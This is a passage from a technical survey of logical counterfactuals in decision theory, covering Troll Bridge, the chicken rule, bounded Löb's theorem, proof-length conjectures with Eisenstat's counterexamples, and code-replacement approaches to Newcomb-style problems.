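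4. So if PA proves C(n), then C(n) is true. PA can verify this, and by Löb's theorem it proves C(n).

The agent therefore crosses only when it explores, and gets blown up every time.

Suppose ε is 2%, so that the agent explores by crossing in 1% of rounds. If it also crossed whenever it wasn't exploring, it would cross in 99% of rounds, and 98 of every 99 crossings would succeed. Crossing would be worth about 9.8 on average, so an agent that learned from experience would keep crossing. If it crosses only to explore, all its crossings fail, and an agent that learned from experience would keep staying. Such an agent could end up with either habit, but an agent that accepts the proof of C(n) can only end up with the bad habit of crossing only to explore.

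Demski claims that this also happens to an exploring agent that uses a logical inductor. The agent might cross successfully for a long time, getting 10 nearly every round and apparently learning that the bridge is safe, but it stops crossing once it finds the proof. He omits the argument because he says it is more complicated than the others, so this claim is less well supported than the two above. The result also depends on how strongly a proof moves the inductor's probabilities, and a modified inductor can cross.

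### Does limited computation help?

No real agent knows all the consequences of PA. Demski says the argument only requires an agent that respects the proofs it has seen and eventually sees the relevant one. A commenter doubts this because the assumption "PA proves C" can mean two things for a limited agent. If it means that a proof exists, the agent may not have found it, and may cross because crossing still looks good. If it means that the agent's own search finds a proof, the assumption is about a system that proves only finitely many things. Such a system can't contain PA, so the ordinary version of Löb's theorem doesn't apply to it.

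Demski replies that an agent can use PA to reason about its own limited search, and points to Critch's bounded version of Löb's theorem. That version also covered the 5-and-10 problem, where the agent searched proofs of up to k characters. It also works for other limits f(k) that grow fast enough with k.

The usual proof of Löb's theorem relies on PA being able to prove that its own proofs exist. In the bounded version, these proofs about proofs must also fit within the limit. Let E(n) be a number such that, if a proof of n characters exists, PA can prove that it exists in at most E(n) characters. Critch requires f(k) to grow faster than E applied to any fixed multiple of log k. The logarithm appears because writing the number k takes about log k characters, so applying a general theorem to one particular k adds about that many characters to a proof.

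Critch expects E to be roughly linear for a well-designed theorem prover, but doesn't prove it. In *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory*, Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues (2026) prove a weaker condition instead. They show that a polynomial of degree 16 is enough for PA with two extra symbols for a program's actions, and they checked the argument in Lean, a program that verifies mathematical proofs. The weaker bound suffices because any fixed power of log k eventually becomes much smaller than k. The 16th power of log₂ k stays above k until k is more than 10³², but the polynomial is only an upper bound, so the theorem may apply for much smaller k.

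Neither paper discusses Troll Bridge, but the theorem seems to apply to it. Suppose an agent checks every proof of up to k characters and gives probability zero to any statement it finds refuted. Let C(k) now be the statement that if this agent crosses, it gets −10. If C(k) has a proof somewhat shorter than k characters, the agent has found it and expects −10 from crossing. It then crosses only because of the chicken rule, so C(k) is true. If PA can verify this for every k, it proves C(k) for every k above some threshold. The proof for a particular k is only about log k characters longer than a fixed general proof, so an agent with a large enough k finds it and does not cross.

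This version assumes that PA can verify how the agent's probabilities respond to a proof, which is easier if the agent follows a simple rule than if it handles uncertainty in a complicated way. It also assumes that the agent finds the proof. An agent that searches selectively might miss it, and Demski agrees that a limited search isn't guaranteed to find it. But limited computation doesn't protect agents in general. An agent with a small limit crosses and gets 10, while one with a large limit can still conclude that it shouldn't cross.

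If the limited agent's chicken rule won't apply, PA can prove this, because the agent searches only finitely many proofs. But the agent may be unable to check it, since Duclaux and colleagues show that a proof that a search has failed can exceed that search's own length limit. For any n, their system proves that no proof of up to n symbols ends in a contradiction, but nobody knows whether it can do so in about n symbols.

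Another commenter suggests that the agent should stop thinking before it reaches the harmful proof. Demski objects that the proof is short, while an agent's first thoughts about a problem are usually poor, so it would have to stop before its estimates were any good. It would also have no way to find out if it had wrongly judged a line of thought to be harmful.

The commenter instead suggests that the agent find the proof and then restore its earlier beliefs. Demski points out that if the agent restores them exactly, it will repeat the same reasoning, and if it leaves itself a warning, the warning may reveal what it was trying to forget. His example is a predictor that rewards one action and punishes all others, but only if the agent has at some point realised this. An agent that realises this and then forgets it no longer knows which action to take, but the predictor still punishes it.

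### Agents that don't reason about proofs

A typical reinforcement learner estimates the value of its actions from past rewards and doesn't prove anything about itself, so it doesn't need the chicken rule. But it does need to explore, and a troll can punish it for that. If it starts with a low estimate for crossing, it crosses only to explore, gets blown up each time, and may never learn to cross.

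Demski doesn't count this as a real case of Troll Bridge, because a learner that starts with a high enough estimate crosses from the first round, finds that the bridge holds, and keeps crossing. In *My Current Take on Counterfactuals* (2021), he tests an example by asking whether it makes crossing impossible or the result depends on the agent's initial beliefs. If the probabilistic agent refused to cross only when it had serious doubts about PA, he would find that perfectly reasonable.

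A harsher troll could blow up the bridge unless the agent has a record of successful crossings. No learner could then ever cross, because its first successful crossing would require an earlier one. But the learner's reaction is reasonable, since it avoids the bridge because every attempt has failed. The agent that reasons logically can have a long record of safe crossings and still become certain that the next one will fail.

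### The dilemma

All these examples of Troll Bridge depend on some form of the chicken rule, which suggests dropping the rule. Demski thinks this would be a severe conclusion, because spurious proofs are much more common than trolls.

Spurious proofs also affect agents with limited computation. Duclaux and colleagues analyse a program for the Prisoner's Dilemma that defects if it can prove "if I cooperate, my opponent defects". Finding a proof makes the program defect, so the "if" part is false and the statement is true, as in the 5-and-10 problem. By the bounded version of Löb's theorem, the program finds such a proof against every opponent once its search limit is large enough, even against one that always cooperates. Critch, Dennis and Russell had expected it to cooperate with that opponent. Defecting happens to give a high payoff there, but the program defects because it has "proved"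 that its cooperation would make the opponent defect.

Demski also considers accepting that Troll Bridge is too hard and that agents will always be vulnerable to this kind of reasoning. He finds this more plausible than calling the agent's certainty about the explosion reasonable. The remaining option is to find another way to reject spurious proofs, which might require a full account of logical counterfactuals.

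The dilemma applies to agents that respect entailment, meaning that they value an action at u whenever they have proved that taking it implies payoff u. Without a chicken rule, such an agent can reject a good action because of a spurious proof. It can still do so with the rule in problems where acting on the rule is penalized, because it can prove that the good action leads to a bad payoff.

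## What a full account of logical counterfactuals must do

The same argument leads an agent to reject the $10 note in the 5-and-10 problem and to refuse to cross the bridge in Troll Bridge. Let a be the action the agent ought to take, and let C be the statement "if the agent takes a, it gets a worse payoff than the alternative brings".

1. Suppose that PA proves C.
2. The agent then gives a a low value.
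3. So it doesn't take a, unless a special rule such as the chicken rule makes it do so.
4. In either case, C is true.
5. PA can verify steps 2 to 4, so by Löb's theorem it proves C.

The chicken rule and the troll both act on step 4:

| Problem | What the agent does if PA proves C | Is C then true? |
|---|---|---|
| 5-and-10, no chicken rule | Takes the $5 | Yes, because it doesn't take the $10 |
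| 5-and-10, chicken rule | Takes the $10 because of the rule, and gets 10 | No |
| Troll Bridge, chicken rule | Stays, or crosses because of the rule and gets −10 | Yes, either way |

The chicken rule works in the 5-and-10 problem because the $10 note is worth 10 even to an agent that takes it for a strange reason. The rule doesn't protect an agent from the troll, because the troll makes the bridge dangerous to exactly the agents that cross for a strange reason. For an agent that explores, exploration is the special rule in step 3, so a troll that punishes exploration has the same effect.

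### Which step to break

One commenter under *My Current Take on Counterfactuals* objects to step 1, arguing that if PA is consistent and the agent crosses, PA can't have proved that crossing is bad, so the derivation starts from a contradiction. Demski replies that logic allows any assumption, because the conclusion holds only under that assumption. For example, the ordinary proof that A implies "not not A" assumes A and then "not A".

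Step 5 holds for any agent that can do enough arithmetic and read its own code. Changing step 3 doesn't help much. If the agent has no special rule, the first row of the table applies again, and if it has a different rule, a troll can punish that rule instead. Step 4 depends on the world, which the agent's designer doesn't control. So an account of counterfactuals that respects entailment without exception fails in one problem or the other, and step 2 is the natural one to reject.

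Step 2 is hard to give up because it follows from a natural view of how an agent considers an action, which Demski calls the inferential theory of counterfactuals. On this view, the agent works out what an action would lead to by adding "I take this action" to what it knows and seeing what follows. "I cross" and "if I cross, the bridge explodes" together imply that the bridge explodes. An agent that evaluates actions this way respects entailment, whether it adds the action to its axioms or conditions its probabilities on it.

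To break step 2, the agent must be able to value an action highly despite a proof that its outcome is bad. A commenter under *Troll Bridge* finds this alarming, because an agent that ignores conclusive evidence about a bridge might ignore it elsewhere too. Demski agrees that this is a sacrifice, but it is limited, because the agent's values conflict with a proof only in a hypothetical case that it never meets. If the agent would cross even after finding a proof of C, and the troll doesn't punish it for that, then a proof of C no longer makes C true, and Löb's theorem no longer applies. The agent crosses, the bridge holds, and C is false, so a sound logic doesn't prove it.

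A full account must do more than break step 2, because an agent that ignored all proofs about its actions would also break it. The other requirements come from the other cases in which agents have gone wrong.

### Requirements with little dispute

An agent needs a usable value for every action it is considering, preferably even for actions it has proved it won't take. For example, an agent that knows it will take the $10 should still value the $5 at 5. Conditional expectation gives 0/0 here, and provable implications give every value at once. Demski calls this a fundamental reason why decision theorists in the tradition of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute use counterfactuals at all. Academic decision theorists mostly adopted causal counterfactuals because they seemed to give better answers. Supporters of the chicken rule can accept that an agent needs usable values but deny that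 it needs them for actions it has proved it won't take, since the rule ensures that it never finds such a proof. However, the rule also causes the loss of self-knowledge that bothered Benson-Tilsen.

The value of an action should also agree with what happens when the agent takes it. Demski writes this as an axiom: if A would be true if B were, and B is true, then A is true. An agent that takes the $10 note expecting 10 and gets 10 satisfies the axiom, whatever it believes about the $5. So the axiom is weak, but it lets the agent test a claim about an action by taking the action.

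The commenter who worried about ignoring evidence thinks this requirement brings back step 2. If the agent has proved that crossing yields −10 but is about to cross because it expects 10, its expectation seems to disagree with reality. Demski answers that the expectation would disagree with logic rather than reality. He wants counterfactuals to match the payoffs the agent sees when it acts, and an agent that has crossed many similar bridges safely has good reason to expect 10.

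The agent's choice also shouldn't depend on the order in which it searches for proofs or on which action it takes by default. In Benson-Tilsen's model, an agent takes the $5 or the $10 depending on which payoff it tries first. Two agents in a Prisoner's Dilemma can fail to cooperate because they check their actions in different orders, and swapping two checks gets an agent across the original troll's bridge. Armstrong and Demski both treat this kind of dependence as a fault, but Armstrong takes it as a reason to distrust the Troll Bridge argument, and Demski as a reason to distrust the agent.

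### Requirements in dispute

A proof that holds only because the agent would accept it shouldn't decide what the agent does. The test is the probabilistic Troll Bridge in which an explosion has a payoff of −0.000001 and a safe crossing has a payoff of 10. The agent should be able to weigh its doubts about PA against these payoffs. Those who think the agent really would make PA inconsistent by crossing reject this requirement, because they take the proof to describe a real consequence of crossing.

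The requirement is also hard to state precisely, because some proofs of this kind are useful. Banning every proof that uses Löb's theorem would prevent the refusal to cross the bridge, but it would also prevent FairBot from cooperating with its copy. A good account has to distinguish the two kinds of proof, and researchers have not agreed on a criterion.

The requirement that an agent take one box in Newcomb's problem has been disputed the longest. *Cheating Death in Damascus* says that neither evidential nor causal decision theory has become the consensus, partly because of disagreement over problems like this one.

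Soares and Fallenstein give a variant that is harder to handle than exact copies. In their Prisoner's Dilemma, the opponent does the same as the agent 80% of the time and the opposite otherwise. With the payoffs used before, the agent's expected payoffs are

- cooperate: 0.8 × 2 + 0.2 × 0 = 1.6
- defect: 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 3 = 1.4

So it should cooperate, though only just, since the two would be equal at 75%. An account that recognises only perfect copies of the agent's program can't get this answer. Functional decision theory evaluates an action by supposing that the agent's decision function returns it wherever that function runs. *Cheating Death in Damascus* doesn't need a theory of logical counterfactuals to apply this to the classic problems, but it says that a full specification needs one, along with a theory of when two algorithms are similar.

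Most of the difficulty lies in handling both Newcomb's problem and Troll Bridge with the same rule. In Newcomb's problem, the agent should accept that if it takes one box, the predictor's model of it does too. In Troll Bridge, it should not accept that if it crosses, PA is inconsistent or the chicken rule has fired. Yet both implications follow from the code, and in both cases the agent's physical action doesn't cause the other fact. An account can pass Troll Bridge by letting the agent hold almost any view of what would happen if it crossed, but it may then also let the agent believe that taking both boxes would earn it an extra $1,000.

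Another requirement is that experience should correct the agent's mistakes, without a rule that forces it to explore. The test is Garrabrant's trader who never loses. Forced exploration defeats the trader, but Demski objects that an agent that has to try everything would eventually press a button that destroys the world. He would have it experiment only when the information seems worth the cost. This has a price too. An agent that wrongly thinks an action is catastrophic may never try it, so any guarantee that the agent learns has to assume something about how dangerous its world is, or how dangerous the agent believes it to be. (Demski adds a stricter constraint, that counterfactual expectations should equal conditional ones, because a bookmaker could otherwise exploit the agent.)

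Finally, an agent with limited computing time should be able to use the account, or approximate it. An agent that searches proofs of up to k characters should cross the bridge whether k is small or large. Soares and Fallenstein don't demand this from a first theory. They describe a proof-based agent that needs a halting oracle and call this "forgivable", because they want to define what it means to choose the best action, not provide a practical algorithm. They argue that without such a definition, it is hard to justify much confidence in any practical method. That seems right, but limited agents have these problems too, because there are bounded versions of Löb's theorem, and an account that relies on an oracle doesn't specify how those agents should use the proofs they have found so far.

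### When a troll is a fair test

Almost any agent can be defeated by some troll. Demski proposes two criteria for deciding whether a troll reveals a fault in the agent. The agent must fail regardless of its initial beliefs, and there must be a sense in which it could have succeeded by crossing.

The probabilistic Troll Bridge meets both criteria. The agent refuses to cross no matter how much it trusts PA, while a program that simply crosses gets 10. In the earlier reinforcement learning examples, the troll that punishes only exploration fails the first criterion, and the troll that requires a record of successful crossings fails the second.

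A commenter under *Troll Bridge* suggests a troll that would defeat every account, including those that break step 2. It counts crossing as dumb if there is a proof that crossing is bad. In its simplest form, the world is

```
U():
    if A() = cross and PA proves "A() = cross → U() = -10": return -10
    if A() = cross:                                         return 10
    otherwise:                                              return 0
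```

Suppose PA proves "A() = cross → U() = −10". If the agent crosses, the first line of U() returns −10, so the statement is true. By Löb's theorem, PA does prove it. This argument doesn't depend on A()'s program, so it applies to every agent, and even a program that crosses without any reasoning gets −10.

This troll meets the first criterion but not the second. An agent that refuses to cross is right, since nobody could have crossed safely. Demski replies that such a troll begs the question of how to evaluate actions, because it punishes anyone whose reasoning departs from entailment. Failing to get agents across this bridge therefore doesn't count against an account that breaks step 2.

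Another troll is harder to dismiss. Suppose the agent takes its counterfactuals from a separate system X, so that proofs in PA no longer determine what it expects from crossing. A commenter under *My Current Take on Counterfactuals* proposes a troll that blows up the bridge if X is inconsistent. If X has the same rules of inference as PA and can describe the agent's program, the original derivation works with X in place of PA. A program that always crosses gets 10 as long as X is consistent, so this troll seems to meet both criteria.

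Demski answers that X should be too weak for the derivation, since counterfactuals that may violate logic can't be required to obey all its rules. The commenter asks why not just drop the troublesome rule from the agent's logic and do without a second system. The agent may still need the rule for its beliefs. Demski wants to respect logic in most of the system and reduce logic's influence only on the choice of action. But the exchange shows that moving counterfactuals into a separate system doesn't help if that system reasons just as PA does.

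The second criterion isn't neutral, however, because saying that the agent could have crossed safely is already a claim about a logical counterfactual. Someone who thinks that crossing would have made PA inconsistent will answer that this agent couldn't have crossed safely, and that a program that always crosses is a different agent. The criteria are useful to people who already think the bridge would have held, but they probably won't persuade anyone else.

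### Is Troll Bridge too hard?

No agent does well in every problem, so one could accept failure in Troll Bridge and keep the chicken rule. Demski takes this view seriously. He doesn't claim that such cases are common, and his example of one that might matter is an alien superintelligence trolling a human-built AI, which he says isn't high on his list of concerns. He defends the problem as a way to find faults in theories of counterfactuals. It is hard to work out what a theory recommends in a complicated real situation, so it makes sense to start with simple situations, even outlandish ones.

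A commenter doubts that the faults found this way are real, because a proof with a few small errors is not a proof and no actual agent has perfectly consistent beliefs. The commenter compares Troll Bridge to a theorem about rockets that holds only if their orbits are perfect conic sections, which real orbits never are. Demski replies that the problem affects any agent whose expectations respect logic, including agents that use probabilities. He adds that an agent's axioms can consistently describe an inconsistent set of probabilities. The commenter finds this intriguing but can't see how such an agent would prove anything about its expected payoff.

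Demski also thinks some learning algorithms may handle Troll Bridge well without teaching us anything about it, because they eventually discard any hypothesis that fails. He says the question of how an agent should reason about the bridge matters to anyone interested in counterfactuals, but he doesn't claim that we will probably need to understand it. Soares and Fallenstein, writing before Demski's post, were more doubtful about the whole project. They ask which laws of logic a program would violate by returning something it doesn't return, and what would happen to other logical facts. They say it isn't clear that these questions are meaningful, or that a satisfactory general method exists.

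If no such method exists, the chicken rule may be close to the best we can do, and losing to an occasional troll would be a minor loss. But agents can also do badly without trolls. The two agents that check their actions in different orders fail to cooperate in an ordinary Prisoner's Dilemma, where nobody punishes them for their reasons. Someone who gives up on Troll Bridge still has to explain what those two agents should expect from each other.

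## Judging counterfactuals by the length of proofs

If PA proves that the agent won't take an action, it also proves every claim about what the action leads to, but some of these claims have much shorter proofs than others. At a workshop on decision theory in May 2015, Garrabrant conjectured that one can use the lengths of the proofs to tell which claims to believe.

Garrabrant conjectured that if the shortest proof of φ → ψ is much shorter than the shortest proof of φ → not-ψ, then ψ is a legitimate counterfactual consequence of φ.

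Most people at the workshop thought this couldn't be right, but they failed to find a good counterexample and started calling it the "Trolljecture". Garrabrant deliberately left three parts of it informal. He could give only examples of a legitimate counterfactual consequence, not a definition. In Newcomb's problem, "the opaque box is empty" is a legitimate consequence of "I take both boxes", even for an agent that takes only one. He suggested reading "much shorter" as "half as long" until somebody found a counterexample. He also didn't fix a proof system, so that a counterexample couldn't succeed only because PA lacks a proof that a stronger system gives in a few lines.

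The conjecture gives a sufficient condition and not a definition, so some legitimate consequences may fail the test.

### Why length might matter

Take a digit of π so far out that computing it takes a very long time, and suppose that it is 7. "If this digit were 4, it would be even" has a proof of a line or two, which uses the assumption that the digit is 4. "If this digit were 4, it would be odd" is also a theorem, but only because the digit isn't 4, and proving that requires computing the digit.

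Slepnev's first agent relied on the same difference in proof length. In Newcomb's problem, it used the code of U() to find short proofs about each action, but the proof that it wouldn't take both boxes was too long for its search to reach.

The difference disappears when the assumption is easy to refute. One commenter considers the false multiplication 52 × 63 = 3126 (the right answer is 3276). Since anyone can refute it in a few lines, every statement has a short proof from it, including that some map needs five colours, which contradicts the four colour theorem, whose proof is very long. But a mistake in multiplication seems to have nothing to do with maps. A much more natural consequence is that 51 × 63 = 3063, which is 63 less than 3126.

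This doesn't refute the conjecture, because the false multiplication also gives a short proof of the opposite claim, that four colours are enough. Neither proof is much shorter than the other, so the conjecture doesn't apply. But it doesn't apply to 51 × 63 = 3063 either, because one can disprove that by doing the multiplication. So the converse of the conjecture looks false, and proof length can't be a complete account of counterfactuals.

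### Eisenstat's counterexample

*A Counterexample to an Informal Conjecture on Proof Length and Logical Counterfactuals* gives a case where the conjecture does apply and seems to give the wrong answer. These are the programs behind Troll Bridge, before anyone added the troll:

```
U():
    if A() = 1 and PA is consistent: return 10
    if A() = 1:                      return 0
    otherwise:                       return 5

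A():
    if PA proves "A() = 1 → U() = 10": return 1
    otherwise:                         return 2
```

PA proves "A() = 1 → U() = 0", by Eisenstat's argument from Gödel's second theorem. It doesn't prove "A() = 1 → U() ≠ 0", because that statement is false in some models of PA. In a model where PA is "inconsistent", the agent's search succeeds, so the agent takes action 1 and gets 0.

Only one of the two opposite claims therefore has a proof, which is the largest possible difference in length. The conjecture then implies that action 1 would bring 0. The same comparison makes "PA is inconsistent" a legitimate consequence of action 1. But PA is consistent, as far as anyone knows, and a program that simply returned 1 would get 10.

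Eisenstat also describes a version that answers the objection that a missing proof has no length to compare. In it, the agent only searches proofs of up to n characters. The proof that action 1 yields 0 still works, and its length grows only with the logarithm of n. PA can now also prove "A() = 1 → U() = 10", by running the agent to the end and showing that it doesn't take action 1. But if PA is consistent, any such proof is longer than n characters. Otherwise the agent would find it and take action 1, and PA would then prove both that it gets 10 and that it gets 0. A large enough n makes the difference in length as big as one likes, so a stricter reading of "much shorter" doesn't help.

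The conjecture can still hold despite this example, but only with a suitable choice of proof system. A system that assumes PA's consistency can prove in a few lines that action 1 brings 10, and Garrabrant had left the proof system open to allow for such cases.

### How the conjecture generalises the chicken rule

According to *Troll Bridge*, proof-length counterfactuals "essentially generalize chicken rules", and the problem began as a counterexample to them. Demski doesn't explain the connection, but one can work it out from the conjecture.

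If φ had a short refutation, then φ → ψ and φ → not-ψ would both have short proofs. So the conjecture applies only when any refutation of φ is long compared with the proof of φ → ψ. The chicken rule for limited searches has a similar effect, because the agent allows slightly longer proofs when searching for proofs about its own action than when searching for proofs about payoffs.

With an oracle, the chicken rule ensures that PA never refutes "the agent takes this action". If PA then proves a payoff for the action, it can't also prove that the action doesn't bring that payoff. Every payoff such an agent finds therefore passes Garrabrant's test, including the 0 in Fallenstein's example and the explosion in Troll Bridge. The test only removes proofs that rely on the agent not taking the action, and the proof that the bridge explodes isn't one of them.

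### Spurious proofs can be short

Demski and Garrabrant raise a difficulty that doesn't involve trolls. Spurious proofs can be short too, and they hardly get longer when the world becomes harder to predict.

Suppose that in the 5-and-10 problem, the $5 note still pays 5 at once, but taking the $10 note starts a long calculation whose result, 10, is the payoff. A direct proof that the $10 note pays 10 has to go through the calculation, so it gets longer as the calculation does. A spurious proof can skip the calculation. For the agent that takes the $5 whenever it can prove that this pays more, Löb's theorem gives a fairly short proof that it takes the $5, and only a few more lines are needed to prove that the $10 note would pay 0.

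When the calculation is trivial, the direct proof is shorter than the spurious one, so comparing lengths favours the right payoff. When the calculation is long enough, even the shortest proof that the $10 note pays 10 is spurious, because it uses the fact that the agent doesn't take the note. The proofs that the note pays 0 and that it pays 10 then have almost the same length, so the conjecture doesn't apply, and an agent that acted on the shortest proof would choose between them by a difference of a few characters. Adding the chicken rule would remove these proofs, but it brings back the Troll Bridge problem.

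### A revised conjecture

*Proof Length and Logical Counterfactuals Revisited* tries to rescue the idea by reasoning from axioms that contradict each other. Its author developed the proposal with Jonathan Lee and Holger Dell at a later workshop. For a given set of axioms, let d(φ) be the length of the shortest proof of φ, or infinity if there is none. The value of φ is then

d(not-φ) / (d(not-φ) + d(φ)),

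which the author reads as something like the probability of φ given the axioms. If the axioms are consistent and prove φ, its value is 1. If they are inconsistent, they prove both φ and not-φ, but the proofs can differ in length. For example, if φ has a proof of 100 characters and not-φ needs 9,900, the value of φ is 0.99.

In Eisenstat's example, we add the axioms "PA is consistent" and "A() = 1" to PA. These contradict each other, but we can still prove in a few lines that U() returns 10. The author's proof that U() returns 0 is longer because it first has to establish Gödel's second theorem, so 10 should get a value near 1 and 0 a value near 0. The author admits that there could be a much shorter proof that U() returns 0.

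The revised conjecture applies this to agents and worlds that depend only on what is provable. It adds to PA the axiom that PA is consistent, then the axiom that the resulting system is consistent, and so on for many steps. Finally, it adds "the agent takes this action". If the conjecture is true, the payoffs with high values are the right counterfactual payoffs.

Every value lies between 1/(N + 2) and (N + 1)/(N + 2), where N is the length of the shortest contradiction. For a contradiction of length 8, that means between 0.1 and 0.9. So one can't be very confident about anything in a world where 1 + 1 = 3, but one can be fairly confident about many things in a world where Fermat's Last Theorem is false, since its proof is presumably very long. The author thinks this may be an advantage, but notes that before Russell's paradox was discovered, mathematicians reasoned mostly coherently from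 axioms for sets that quickly lead to a contradiction. A commenter suggests measuring length by how long a particular reasoner takes to find the proof. That would explain the Russell case, but it would make counterfactuals depend on who is reasoning.

The same commenter notes that mathematicians normally add important theorems to the starting points for their proofs. If Gödel's second theorem is already one of them, the contradiction in Eisenstat's example is much easier to reach. The value of 10 would then fall, even though nothing about the agent or its world had changed.

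### Values that aren't probabilities

An agent would also have trouble computing an expected payoff from these values. The author sketches a case in which φ has a value of 2/3, but the values of "φ and ψ" and "φ and not-ψ" add up to at least 0.79. The best guarantee in the discussion is that if there is a short proof that two payoffs for the same action are different, they can't both have values much above 2/3.

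*Counterfactual Induction* tries to build a logical inductor whose prices follow proof lengths in impossible worlds. It aims to avoid ordinary conditional probabilities, partly because traders can cheaply manipulate them when the condition is very improbable. The obvious way to value φ under impossible assumptions is to divide the length of the shortest proof of a contradiction from φ and the assumptions by the length of the shortest such proof from the assumptions alone. A statement that quickly leads to a contradiction gets a low value. But if neither φ nor not-φ makes a contradiction easier to reach, both get a value of 1, and traders can't profit from prices that keep fluctuating, so the market may never settle.

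The author therefore requires the two values to add up to 1, and adds other conditions, such as giving statements equal values if simple logic shows they are equivalent. The resulting values still aren't probabilities. Take four events, exactly one of which happens, and suppose that every group of one, two or three events has a value of 1/2. Each event belongs to three of the four groups of three, so the probabilities of those groups must add up to 3. Their values add up to only 2, so a trader could make a sure profit by betting on all four groups. The author replaces probabilities with a looser kind of price, but hadn't managed to show that all the conditions can hold together. Even if they can, the prices still depend on proof length, and a further example from Eisenstat suggests that proof length is a poor guide to counterfactuals.

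### A second counterexample

*Proof Length and Logical Counterfactuals Revisited* now opens with a note that the revised conjecture also fails, because of a counterexample by Eisenstat. The counterexample in the comments is for a slightly stronger version, which assumes that PA is sound and not just consistent. It uses a statement X that is unrelated to the agent and has no short proof or refutation. For example, X could be "this distant digit of π is even", where the digit is actually 7.

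```
U():
    if A() = 1 and X is true: return 10
    if A() = 1:               return 0
    otherwise:                return 5

A():
    if PA has a short proof of "A() = 1 → U() = 10": return 1
    otherwise:                                       return 2
```

The agent finds no such proof, so it takes action 2 and gets 5. Action 1 would have given 0, because the digit is odd. But if we add to PA the axioms that PA is sound and that A() = 1, we can prove U() = 10 in a few lines, without working out the digit. The agent is coded to take action 1 only if PA has a short proof of "A() = 1 → U() = 10", and since PA is sound, that implication is true. A proof of U() = 0 would seem to require working out the digit or running the agent's whole search, though this part of the argument is informal, because the axioms are inconsistent. So 10 gets a high value, as if taking action 1 would have made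 the digit even.

Here comparing lengths makes a bad action look good, the reverse of the first counterexample. An agent that chose by these values would give up a sure 5 for nothing. However, the revised conjecture is only about how an observer should judge an agent's options, not about what an agent that used the values would do. It is also unclear whether the values would help in harder versions of Newcomb's problem. If the predictor fills the box only when it can prove within a fixed number of steps that the agent takes one box, one guess in the comments is that payoffs of 1,000,000 and 0 would both get a value of about 1/2.

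One commenter at first saw nothing wrong with the answer of 10, reasoning that if the agent had taken action 1, there would have been a short proof and X would have been true. The commenter then noticed that the original conjecture had failed because of the same kind of inference, from an action back to the mathematical facts that would have produced it. They still considered proof length the best candidate available, because an agent seems to need some such inferences to handle programs that are logically related to its own. They also considered replacing the agent's code with its action wherever the code appears in the world program, but that would miss a different program that depends on the same mathematical facts.

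## Changing the agent's output, and reasoning about impossible worlds

Accounts based on proof length leave the agent's code unchanged and assume an action that contradicts it, so they require reasoning from contradictory axioms. Changing the code first avoids the contradiction. An action's value is then the result of running the world program with every occurrence of A() replaced by that action.

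People already judge agents this way from the outside. Demski and Garrabrant remark that examples of correct counterfactual reasoning don't seem hard to write down, because one can plug different agents into a decision problem and see which takes the right action. An agent could try to do the same with itself.

### Replacing the agent with a constant

In the 5-and-10 problem, replacing A() with 10 gives a program U₁₀() that returns 10, and replacing it with 5 gives a program U₅() that returns 5. An agent that compares the two outputs takes the $10.

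Suppose the agent still takes the $5 whenever it can prove that the $5 pays more, which now means proving "U₅() is greater than U₁₀()". A proof of this statement would make the agent take the $5, but taking the $5 would not make the statement true, because neither U₅() nor U₁₀() contains A(). So the agent's code can't be used to prove in PA that the statement is true if it is provable, and Löb's theorem doesn't apply. The agent also doesn't need a chicken rule, because it can be certain that it will take the $10 and still value the $5 at 5.

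In Troll Bridge, replacing A() with "cross" gives

```
U_cross():
    if PA is inconsistent: return -10
    otherwise:             return 10
```

PA can't prove that this program returns 10, since that would prove PA's own consistency. If PA is sound, it doesn't prove that the program returns −10 either. An agent that insists on proof therefore stays off the bridge, but it is unsure whether the bridge would hold, which is the attitude Demski thought reasonable. An agent that gives probability p to PA being inconsistent values crossing at 10(1 − p) − 10p, or 10 − 20p, so it crosses if p is below one half. With p at 1 in 10,000, crossing is worth 9.998.

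The version of the troll that checks the agent's probabilities is more awkward. That troll blows up the bridge if the agent crosses after giving crossing probability zero, so the world program mentions A() twice, once as the thing that crosses and once inside the statement "A() = cross", whose probability the troll looks up. If we replace both, the troll looks up the probability of "cross = cross", which isn't zero if PA is consistent, and the bridge holds. If we replace only the one that does the crossing, the bridge explodes exactly when this statement is true:

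D: the agent gives probability zero to "A() = cross".

The circular argument then returns, even though this agent has no chicken rule:

1. Suppose that PA proves D. The agent then gives probability zero to a safe crossing, so it expects at most 0 from crossing and stays. (As before, it stays if the two values are equal.)
2. PA can verify step 1. If PA proves D, it also proves that it proves D, and so it proves that the agent stays.
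3. The agent gives probability zero to everything PA refutes, including "A() = cross". So D is true.
4. PA can carry out steps 1 to 3, so it proves □D → D, and by Löb's theorem it proves D.

The agent stays off the bridge. Whether code replacement works here depends on whether a statement about the agent counts as an occurrence of the agent.

### A predictor that runs a different program

The same difficulty appears in Newcomb's problem without any troll. Suppose that the predictor doesn't call A() but runs B(), which is the same algorithm written in another programming language:

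```
U():
    opaque = 1,000,000 if B() = 1, otherwise 0
    if A() = 1: return opaque
    otherwise:  return opaque + 1,000
```

Replacing A() with 1 or 2 doesn't change B(), so taking both boxes pays $1,000 more whatever B() returns, and the agent takes both. B() is the same algorithm as A(), so it also returns 2, the opaque box is empty, and the agent gets $1,000. If the predictor had called A() by name, the agent would have replaced that call too, taken one box and received $1,000,000.

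Soares and Fallenstein (2015), in *Toward Idealized Decision Theory*, ask how an agent is supposed to recognise its own algorithm in a foreign programming language or in deliberately obscured code. They add that other programs can be correlated with the agent without referring to it, for example by relying on an imperfect model of what it will do. Slepnev's proof-based agent did better here, since it treated a scrambled copy of itself correctly as long as PA could prove the two programs equivalent.

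Replacing everything that PA proves equivalent to A() would fix the example above, but it changes too much and brings back the problem in Troll Bridge. PA can prove that the proof-based agent in Troll Bridge crosses if and only if PA is inconsistent. Supposing that the agent crosses would then also mean supposing that PA is inconsistent, in which case the bridge explodes.

Modeling the agent's action as a single adjustable constant also leaves out the hardware that computes it. Soares and Fallenstein consider an agent that might overheat, in a world where some actions take more computation than others. If the model doesn't include the agent's transistors, it isn't obvious how the agent could take the heat into account.

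### A forum proposal and the charge that it is causal decision theory

The forum post *A possible resolution to spurious counterfactuals* describes a more careful form of code replacement. The world program takes an agent as its input. To consider a choice, the agent constructs a new agent that makes that choice in one specified situation and otherwise runs the old code. The original agent then looks for proofs about what the world program returns when given the new agent.

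The new agent also receives a pointer to itself, so in other situations it knows about the change. In the post's example, the agent chooses twice and gets the corresponding prize only if the choices match. When the agent considers a different first choice, its later self can match it.

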